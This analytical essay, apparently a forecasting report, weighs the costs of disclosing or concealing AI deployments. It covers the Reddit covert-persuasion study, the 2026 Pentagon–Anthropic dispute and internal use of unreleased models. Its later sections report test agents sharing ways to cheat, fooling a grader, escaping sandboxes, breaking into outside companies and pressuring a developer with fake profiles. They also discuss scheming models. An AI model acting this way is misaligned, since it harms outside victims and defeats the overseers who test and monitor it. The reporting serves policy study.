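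Ratings of the AFM's competence fell by 0.22 points on a 5-point scale in the control group, where many people had already seen the news. They fell by 0.26 among people who read the press release and by about 0.5 among those who read an article. The participants came from the regulator's consumer panel, which was 81 percent male with an average age of 61, so the drops may be different in the wider public.

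The experiment compares an organization's wording with the press's wording, because the newspapers were reporting an error that the AFM had announced itself. The press release did no significant harm, which can be useful as evidence for confessing early, but most people hear about a disclosure through the press. Disclosing therefore probably does more harm than experiments with a neutral label or a calm press conference suggest.

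### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The forum bans undisclosed AI content. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. A separate language model guessed people's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so the accounts could tailor their arguments.

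Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

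The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, as their approved research plan required. The moderators complained to the university. Its ethics commission replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members in a post that included the university's reply and a list of the accounts (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*).

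Two days later the university still stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). But Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the company was considering legal action and that the results would not be published. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes the university as saying that the researchers had decided against publication "of their own accord".

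The researchers also apologized, and the university promised stricter reviews. The university said it was not responsible for the project, since the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

The university knew the main facts weeks before the public did, and during that time it issued a warning and defended publication. After the dispute became public, the researchers gave up the paper and faced legal demands. Publicity therefore made a large difference, even though the experiment was already over.

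The case can't show how much of the anger was about concealment, because deceiving people was part of the experiment. The researchers could not have announced that a machine would pose as a rape survivor and then carried on as planned. They got little credit for coming forward, perhaps because they told the moderators, while the people they had experimented on heard about it from someone else.

The anger also did not depend on evidence that the AI had changed many minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) found that a chatbot covertly arguing against people's views for eight weeks moved opinion by only about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. The Reddit accounts were closer to the open conversation, since they argued openly and hid only that they were AI.

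### The break-even chance of exposure

An owner who discloses a system pays a fairly certain cost, $C_D$. An owner who conceals it pays a larger cost, $C_E$, but only if the system comes to light, which has probability $p$. The expected cost of concealment is $pC_E$, so the two choices cost the same when

$$p^* = \frac{C_D}{C_E}.$$

If the chance of exposure is higher than $p^*$, the owner does better by disclosing.

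In the CDC experiment, if the early label really lowered trust in the agency by 0.18 points, exposure lowered it by $0.18+0.50=0.68$ points. The break-even chance of exposure is then $0.18/0.68$, or 26 percent, and above that disclosure loses less trust on average. If the label did not lower trust, disclosure is the better choice whenever there is any chance of exposure.

The probability of discovery has to cover the whole time the owner would keep the system secret. At the 16 percent a year estimated earlier for the benefits office, the cumulative probability passes 26 percent after about 21 months. An office planning a six-month trial might expect to gain by staying silent, but one planning to use the system for years should expect to lose.

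This result depends on whether exposure adds a fixed penalty, whatever the owner was hiding, or multiplies the damage that disclosure would have done. The table uses the Swiss leak penalty of 0.69 points for the first assumption and the CDC ratio of 0.68 to 0.18 for the second.

| Cost of disclosing (points of trust) | Break-even if exposure adds 0.69 points | Break-even if exposure multiplies the cost by 3.8 |
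|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 74% | 26% |

If being found out adds a fixed penalty, owners of the most alarming systems have the least reason to disclose, because most of the damage would come from the facts themselves. This would help explain why companies hide their worst cyberattacks. The Swiss experiment can't show whether the penalty is fixed, because all the facts in it were mild. But forecasters should be wary of assuming that an owner will disclose just because being found out would be worse.

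Sometimes disclosure would end the program. The Reddit moderators wrote that they would have refused permission, and Crypto AG could not have sold its machines if it had named its owners. In such cases $C_D$ includes the whole value of the program and may exceed $C_E$. If it does, the break-even chance is above 100 percent, and an owner who considers only its own costs will prefer secrecy to disclosure even if exposure is certain. The owner could also choose not to run the program.

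### Costs that the experiments miss

Participants in most of these experiments judged invented situations that they had no reason to care about for long. An air-pollution bill and a post about strep throat are much less threatening than software that could stop someone's benefits. Anger about a serious harm might outweigh the effect of how people found out, or people might see concealment as far more sinister when they have something to lose. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

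They also gave everyone the news and measured the reaction immediately. In practice, a routine notice reaches few people, while an exposure may get front-page coverage, which would lower the break-even chance. The immediate measurement matters less if the damage from disclosure and exposure fades at the same speed, because their ratio then stays the same. But exposure is more likely to bring lawsuits, inquiries and canceled contracts, which last longer than a bad impression.

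In *Documents and democracy*, Maxey and Butler found that Americans generally tolerate official secrecy but lose confidence in democratic institutions when the White House abuses it. The public may therefore punish concealment of a classified deployment less than concealment by a benefits office, unless the documents show that officials used secrecy to hide misconduct.

The break-even formula counts only the owner's costs. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that researchers have to inform participants about risks "even if those risks are low". On that view, people are entitled to know whether or not anyone would have found out. Disclosure also has practical value, because a claimant who loses benefits after a false fraud flag can't challenge software they don't know about. An office that relied on the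 formula would keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure was low enough, however many claimants the software had wrongly flagged.

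## The exposure of classified military AI in 2026

On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. In February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the operation. This is the closest case so far to the exposure of a secret AI program. It is also a fair test of the earlier estimates, because most of the cases behind them are years older.

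The military had used Claude through Palantir, according to the *Journal*'s report, which To Vima (2026) republished. The *Journal* relied on unnamed insiders, which makes this a leak, but its report didn't establish what Claude had done. Such tools can do anything from summarizing documents to controlling drones. Anthropic would not confirm the story but said that any use of Claude had to follow its usage policies, which ban using the model to facilitate violence. The Defense Department declined to comment.

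Only part of this deployment was secret. Anthropic had won a public Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million the summer before, so anyone who followed the subject knew that the military had Claude, but not that the military had used it in a raid. Many military AI deployments will probably also have a public contract and secret uses.

### From the raid to the blacklist

Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in dispute when the story appeared. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, but Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Journal* had also reported that officials were considering canceling the contract. The leak may have made it harder for either side to back down quietly.

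On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that officials threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Amodei refused on February 26.

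President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products about an hour before the deadline. Soon after the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. The government usually applies this label to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network.

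Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days, by September 2.

The Pentagon took months to replace Claude after the ban was announced. The military was still using Claude, which was part of Maven, in the Iran campaign after the announcement, according to *Washington Post* sources cited by Capital Brief. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said that some Maven users preferred OpenAI's newer models or found xAI's Grok faster. By October 5 the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools,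 according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story published in Prensa Libre.

### What the two sides say happened

The government used the Maduro raid in its case against Anthropic. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He said this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. But according to news reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid.

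Both accounts are consistent with someone at Anthropic having asked Palantir about the raid, but the two sides disagree about whether the question was a threat. A supplier with a usage policy has an obvious reason to ask how a customer used its product, though the question would understandably worry an officer planning the next raid.

They also disagree about how much control Anthropic had. The company said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The appeals court's majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. This is reasonable, since a company without a kill switch can still train its next model to refuse a task, but the same is true of every AI supplier, including the ones that replaced Anthropic.

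The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and objected only to a supplier restricting lawful uses. If that was true, Anthropic's two limits would hardly have restricted it in practice. But the two sides could still have disagreed in the middle of an operation about what counted as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. Michael conceded that the Pentagon had made a separate mistake by relying on a single model. If it had used several suppliers, any one company's limits would have mattered less.

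### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under section 3252, a procurement law. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Her order permanently blocked the wider campaign against the company, including the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with it. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

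On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2 to 1. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions about AI.

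Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", describe deceptive acts, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that the company's likely replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it can't order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. On October 13, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case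 Next?*, 2026). Those three cases are weak evidence, since full-court rehearings are rare and the number of requests is unstated. But the conflicting rulings and the dissent improve Anthropic's chances.

### What a 295 percent rise in uninstalls means

Consumers turned on OpenAI at once. On Saturday, February 28, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295 percent more often than the day before. One-star reviews rose 775 percent, and Claude became the top app in Apple's US store. These figures come from the data firm Sensor Tower, in a post by Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

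The 295 percent is a change in a daily rate, and it says nothing by itself about the share of users who left. Let $r$ be the share of users who delete the app on a normal day, $g$ the average increase in that rate, and $d$ the number of days it lasts. The extra loss is then about

$$r \times g \times d.$$

Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT deletions over the four days to March 3 averaged 200 percent above the previous month's level, so $g$ is 2 and $d$ is 4. If a hypothetical one user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, the boycott led an extra 0.8 percent of users to delete it in those four days. If the normal rate is one in 5,000, the extra loss was under 0.2 percent.

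Sensor Tower's usage figures also suggest a small loss. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but only 2 percent over the week. Visits to its website fell 17 percent over the same period. Both weekly changes seem to be measured from a Monday to the following Sunday, so some of each fall may reflect people working less at weekends.

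Claude's first-place ranking in the App Store was based on new downloads, and Claude started from a very small base. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60 percent since the start of the year. If Claude's mobile audience grew at the same rate, and every new user had abandoned ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost only about 0.6 percent of its mobile audience.

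Claude had also begun to climb Apple's App Store rankings before the dispute peaked. It ranked 124th on January 28, and Anthropic then ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Some people who joined the boycott had other complaints about OpenAI. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* mentions anger over OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a group supporting Trump.

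ChatGPT was already losing market share before the Pentagon deal became public. Its share of the app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, or about 2 points a month, Fortune (2026) reported from data by the research firm Apptopia. Its share of daily users in the United States fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. A forecaster who attributed all of ChatGPT's decline between January and June to the boycott would have included about 10 points that the earlier trend alone could explain.

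### Whether the boycott lasted

ChatGPT deletions stayed high for weeks, then fell from 413 percent above the previous year's level in March to 132 percent above it in April, according to Sensor Tower figures relayed in AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites*. If deletions were about equal in March and April 2025, the excess fell by about two-thirds in a month, a half-life of less than three weeks. Concern about civil liberties after the Snowden leaks took at least three months to halve. Growing competition from other chatbots would probably have raised deletions in 2026 anyway, so the part of the excess caused by the boycott may have faded even faster.

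ChatGPT kept growing. In June it had more than a billion monthly users, although its market share had fallen below half (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). In late July it was close to a billion weekly users, a target OpenAI had meant to reach by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). The boycott can't explain the missed deadline, because the deal came two months after it. By November ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, 200 million more than two months earlier (ClawBeat, 2026, *OpenAI*).

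These totals are worldwide, so they might not show a lasting loss among Americans who care about surveillance. ChatGPT had about 81 percent of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), but no app had even half of daily use in the United States in March, according to Blacker (2026). Forecasters have to specify in advance which measure they mean by "losing customers", or both sides will be able to claim they were right.

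Polls describe the wider public better than app deletions do. Quinnipiac's March survey, taken soon after the dispute, found respondents evenly split on military AI surveillance, which is hard to reconcile with a national revolt. Demand Progress said its own March poll showed strong opposition to the use of AI for spying and war, but the sponsor and the wording probably explain much of the difference. A single result from either poll can't show how many people the dispute persuaded.

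### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI revised its Pentagon contract three days after signing it. Altman admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. The first version, which OpenAI published in part, let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but left unclear whether monitoring with some constraints was allowed.

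Under the new wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The data clause matters because a government may not need a warrant for location records it can buy. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. As of March 3, the two sides had agreed on the additions but not formally signed them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

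The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could let a military office argue, for instance, that software reading messages collected under Section 702 was not deliberately tracking the Americans who appear in them. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's changing explanations during the week only raised more questions about what the company would refuse.

The amendments didn't change the terms on weapons. The contract forbids OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI relies more on practical barriers. It supplies the models only through the cloud, which it says rules out running them inside a fully autonomous weapon, and it runs its own safety filters with cleared staff involved. It also says the government can't loosen the limits by changing laws or policies later, because the contract refers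 to the current ones. OpenAI can cancel if the government breaks the terms, but that would be a much more frightening step after what happened to Anthropic.

The revision's new protections cover only "U.S. persons and nationals", so people in other countries gained nothing from it, even though the dispute followed a raid in Caracas. Congress's reforms after earlier exposures mostly had the same limit. The revision took days rather than years because a company could agree to it without a vote.

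### The contracts behind the dispute

The public did not see the original agreements until September. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages cover the contracts, each worth up to $200 million, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, as well as later amendments.

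The companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included "warfighting", intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. These prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the military's classified networks. All four contracts also provided for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, said the papers seemed to be the first to spell out the extent of this collaboration. The official announcements in 2025 had mentioned only efficiency and technological advantage.

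Heavy redactions hide much of the detail, and only one of the contracts deals with OpenAI's classified deployment. The Intercept is still waiting for the government to release the equivalent documents from the other companies. Even so, the released documents are better evidence than the February leak, because they show what each company promised.

Consumers showed no comparable anger. ChatGPT added its 200 million weekly users in roughly the two months after the documents appeared. It might have grown faster without the disclosure, but that figure shows no sign of a second boycott. Contract paperwork from the previous year is less dramatic than a president blacklisting a company, and by September it was already widely known that AI companies worked for the Pentagon.

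### How well the record predicted this

| Question | What the earlier evidence suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How would the raid use come out? | Quickly, probably through a leak | A leak to a newspaper in the following month |
| Would its use abroad cause a consumer backlash? | Probably a weak one | Claude gained users |
| Would the program end? | A 5 to 10 percent chance within a year | The work moved to other suppliers |
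| Whom would new safeguards protect? | Mainly the country's own residents | Only Americans |
| How would the government treat its supplier? | As a partner to protect | It blacklisted the supplier |
| What would anger customers most? | A secret coming out | A deal announced in public |

The correct predictions deserve only modest credit. If the military is still using AI in this way in February 2027, that outcome will favor a forecast that gave a policy reversal a 7.5 percent chance over one that gave it 50 percent, but only by odds of $0.925/0.5$, or less than 2 to 1. That is too little to refute the 50 percent forecast.

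The reasoning behind this successful forecast would have failed badly on the similar question of whether the Pentagon would stop using Claude for classified work within a year. It would have given a low probability, since exposed programs rarely end, but the Pentagon stopped after eight months. Forecasters often score themselves by the squared gap between their probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A 7.5 percent forecast scores 0.006 if the answer is no and 0.86 if it is yes. The deployment ended because Claude's maker wanted limits on it, while the activity that critics objected to continued.

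None of the comparison cases suggested that a government would punish its own supplier. In the older cases, suppliers faced danger from customers, courts and their own staff, and the government helped them. Congress protected phone companies from lawsuits in 2008, and the Pentagon didn't punish Google for leaving Maven. An AI supplier is different because it can keep shaping how its product behaves after the sale, while a telegraph company had no control over messages once it handed them over.

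Two American AI suppliers in these cases refused the Pentagon something important, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026, and the government punished only Anthropic. The rule of thumb used for Section 702 gives a $(1+1)/(2+2)$, or 50 percent, chance that the next refusal will be punished, but that figure mostly reflects how little evidence there is. Which administration is in power probably matters more than the average. Refusals should also become rarer, since Google and several other companies accepted broad terms after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

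The punishment may also make future secrets less likely to come out. Michael's memo treated an executive's question about a raid as evidence of a security risk, so other suppliers now have a reason not to ask. If they don't learn how the military uses their models, their employees can't object or leak. OpenAI's cleared engineers could make exposure more likely, because they may see more of the classified work than Anthropic's staff did, but they would risk prosecution if they talked about it.

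The ChatGPT boycott is less surprising than the blacklisting. The Clipper chip and Apple's photo scanning had already shown that an announcement can cause an uproar, but a comparison limited to secret programs leaves out such cases. The experiments on disclosure were also misleading here because they compared two ways of learning the same fact, while OpenAI's customers were reacting to different facts from those in the raid story. The argument had become about surveillance of Americans, OpenAI had accepted a deal hours after a rival lost its own for refusing, and the rival offered a similar free app.

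The case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would have done better to keep its deal secret. It does suggest checking whether the supplier sells to consumers who can easily switch, and whether a competitor has just turned down the same work. The benefits office's American vendor would face little risk of a boycott if every rival had bid for the contract. If one had publicly refused to scan claimants' emails, the vendor could expect a week of heavy deletions, and its managers might demand to renegotiate, well before parliament held its first hearing.

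## Unannounced use of advanced models inside AI companies

An AI company that uses a new model only on its own computers isn't targeting particular people or places, unlike the benefits office, whose software reads particular people's emails, or the military, which used Claude in a raid on a particular city. The company's staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help train the next model. If a newspaper finds out, it will report that a company used its own product before selling it.

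Most of the surveillance cases are a poor guide to how people will react to internal deployment. Those cases suggest that the reaction depends on whether the targets live at home or abroad, but internal deployment has no target group. It usually leaves no victim for reporters to interview and no plaintiff who can show a court an injury. SHAMROCK had already copied millions of telegrams when the Senate found it, whereas the main objection to an internal model is that it might do harm later. People will disagree about whether there is anything to be angry about, depending on how likely they think that harm is.

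### What can go wrong in private

Stix and colleagues point out that an internal model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than anything the company sells. They expect companies to use such models for AI research, because skilled researchers are scarce and expensive. A company whose model can do that work has a reason not to sell it to competitors, so some of the most capable models may never go on sale.

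Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly use a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its makers didn't intend, to do its research. The model could then influence its successors and gain access to more computers before anyone noticed. The second is that a model that works as intended might speed up research so much that its owner gains power that governments and voters don't know about and can't check. The paper recommends testing for scheming before internal use, restricting who may use the model, and telling selected government agencies what the model can do.

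Delaney and Acharya, in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), worry more about theft and sabotage. A rival government that stole an internal model would catch up at once, whereas stealing a released model would still leave it months behind. Security has already failed in smaller ways. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A saboteur could also plant a flaw in a model that helps build later models, and the flaw might spread to them.

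Delaney and Acharya also warn that an accident involving AI could anger the public and lead to crippling regulation. They write that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, regulation became so strict that construction of new American nuclear plants stalled until 2013. The accidents explain only part of the stall, because utilities had already begun canceling reactors before 1979 as costs rose. Still, a reactor is a better comparison for an internal model than a wiretap is, because a reactor harms nobody until something goes wrong.

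### The accidental exposure of Mythos

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*. The public learned of the model by accident 30 days later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One of them, a draft announcement, described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error, closed off the files and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

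Journalists treated the leak mainly as carelessness. A companion article, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), called it "a significant security lapse". Gizmodo's *Leaked Anthropic Model Presents ‘Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks,’ Much to Pentagon’s Pleasure* described it as embarrassing but also "a pretty good ad for Anthropic", which was reportedly considering a stock market listing. It noted that AI companies often stress how dangerous a model is to show how powerful it is.

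Investors sold shares in security software companies. CrowdStrike, Zscaler and Palo Alto fell by an average of about 6 percent the next day, according to XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026). Investors were probably reacting to what the models could do, not to the secrecy. Similar shares had dropped in February after Anthropic openly released a security tool, according to Quinn's *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*. They dropped again in April after the official announcement of Mythos, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

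Emil Michael, a Pentagon official already opposing Anthropic in the supply-chain dispute, posted, "Is it not clear yet that we have a problem here?" Gizmodo doubted his sincerity because the Pentagon had been demanding wider use of Anthropic's models.

Formal measures followed Anthropic's own statements in April about the model's hacking skills. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2 that set up a voluntary 30-day government review of very capable models. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access. Because Anthropic couldn't easily tell who was foreign, it temporarily withdrew the model from everyone. Both measures concerned who outside the company could use the model, and neither was a response to Anthropic's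 private use of it.

None of these critics complained that Anthropic had kept Mythos quiet for a month. They had little to complain about, since the company confirmed the story at once and made its own announcement 12 days later. The case is therefore weak evidence of how people would react if a company had used a model for a year and denied having it.

### Models that shared notes on cheating

In the summer of 2026 the public learned about unreleased models that had harmed someone. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using problems so hard that some may have been impossible. In May an internal team saw one of the agents (copies of a model working on tasks) using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The agents were swapping ideas for cheating on the test. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, but on-call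 staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, peaked between July 11 and 13 without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been hacked, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

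OpenAI (2026) says the model that led the intrusion was a research prototype "never intended for public release", but keeping it from customers did not protect Hugging Face.

OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. It said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automatic grader. The two groups counted 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The missed warnings of May and June became public only in August. Forecasters who judge such an incident by its first press release will probably underestimate it.

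OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, and other organizations also came forward. The table lists the causes each organization gave.

| Disclosure in 2026 | Cause | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 21 | Models found a way out of a closed test | Break-in at Hugging Face and misuse of a few accounts elsewhere |
| Anthropic, July 30 | A test environment had internet access by mistake | Break-ins at three organizations |
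| UK AI Security Institute, August 4 | Testers had deliberately allowed internet access | An Anthropic model used fake profiles to pressure a software developer, who refused its code |
| Meta, by early August | A contractor wrongly allowed internet access | Break-in at a company that shared its name with a fictional target |

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had got into real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

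Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had only about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1{,}000}{141{,}006}\right)^6 \approx 0.04.$$

An AI company can be unaware of what its own models have done, which differs from every surveillance case. The NSA, for example, knew that it was copying telegrams. Formulas that predict leaks from the number of insiders don't work for a secret that no insider knows. Such incidents come out when a victim notices or the company searches for them, and Anthropic searched only after a competitor had been embarrassed.

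### Officials reacted more than the public

Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) ordered the company to preserve its records. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. Activists protested outside an OpenAI office, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. OpenAI shut down the prototype, paused some work and delayed its next model, Astra.

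The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, and Alabama subpoenaed it. Anthropic had reported its break-ins before the victims noticed them, which should have helped if the experiments on disclosure are a good guide. But Anthropic's models had used access that someone left open, while OpenAI's had broken out and attacked in the hundreds, so candor can't fully explain the difference in how officials responded.

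Most of the public seems to have missed the affair. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that tested arguments for AI regulation. In July, quoting AI executives' warnings did little to persuade conservatives that catastrophic risks were plausible. In August, the researchers instead told new groups about the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and this argument was much more persuasive. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the break-in may not fully explain the difference.

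Polls show broad support for regulation but no clear jump after OpenAI's admission. In Britain, YouGov found that 56 percent of respondents put most of the blame on the company that built an AI system if it broke into other organizations' computers during testing, and 64 percent wanted companies to be legally liable for such damage. But people already held strict views before the admission. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published eight days earlier, found that 89 percent of American adults wanted companies to publish their safety-test results.

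Anger about AI has also been growing. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about it rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, or about half a point a month. At a steady rate, the share would have risen only a point or so between the break-in and the poll, but two readings can't show whether the rise was steady.

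The incidents led to subpoenas and delays but no obvious change in public opinion. Officials may have acted because they expected voters to care once they heard the story, and the focus groups suggest this was a sound guess.

### The argument over secret development

Kokotajlo thinks secret development is unsafe because only a few dozen people would be able to find out whether a very powerful model was trustworthy. In the AI Futures Project essay, he estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He also thinks secrecy is illegitimate because, even if the model did exactly what it was told, a handful of executives and officials would hold enormous power over people who didn't know it existed. He wants companies to publish what their internal models can do and why they believe the models are safe, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored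 access.

Defenders of secrecy reply that this would help thieves, because a foreign spy could use a public list of capabilities to choose which company to rob, and any researcher with access could leak information. Kokotajlo answers that the Chinese government will find out anyway, and that an argument for why a model is safe doesn't help anyone build one. He would still guard the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. His answer deals with spies better than it deals with leaks from 10,000 researchers, some of whom would be careless.

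Misuse is a stronger reason to hold a model back. Anthropic's draft announcement described a plan to give Mythos to defenders first, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, but argues that wider release lets more defenders prepare and spares society a sudden jump in what AI can do. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

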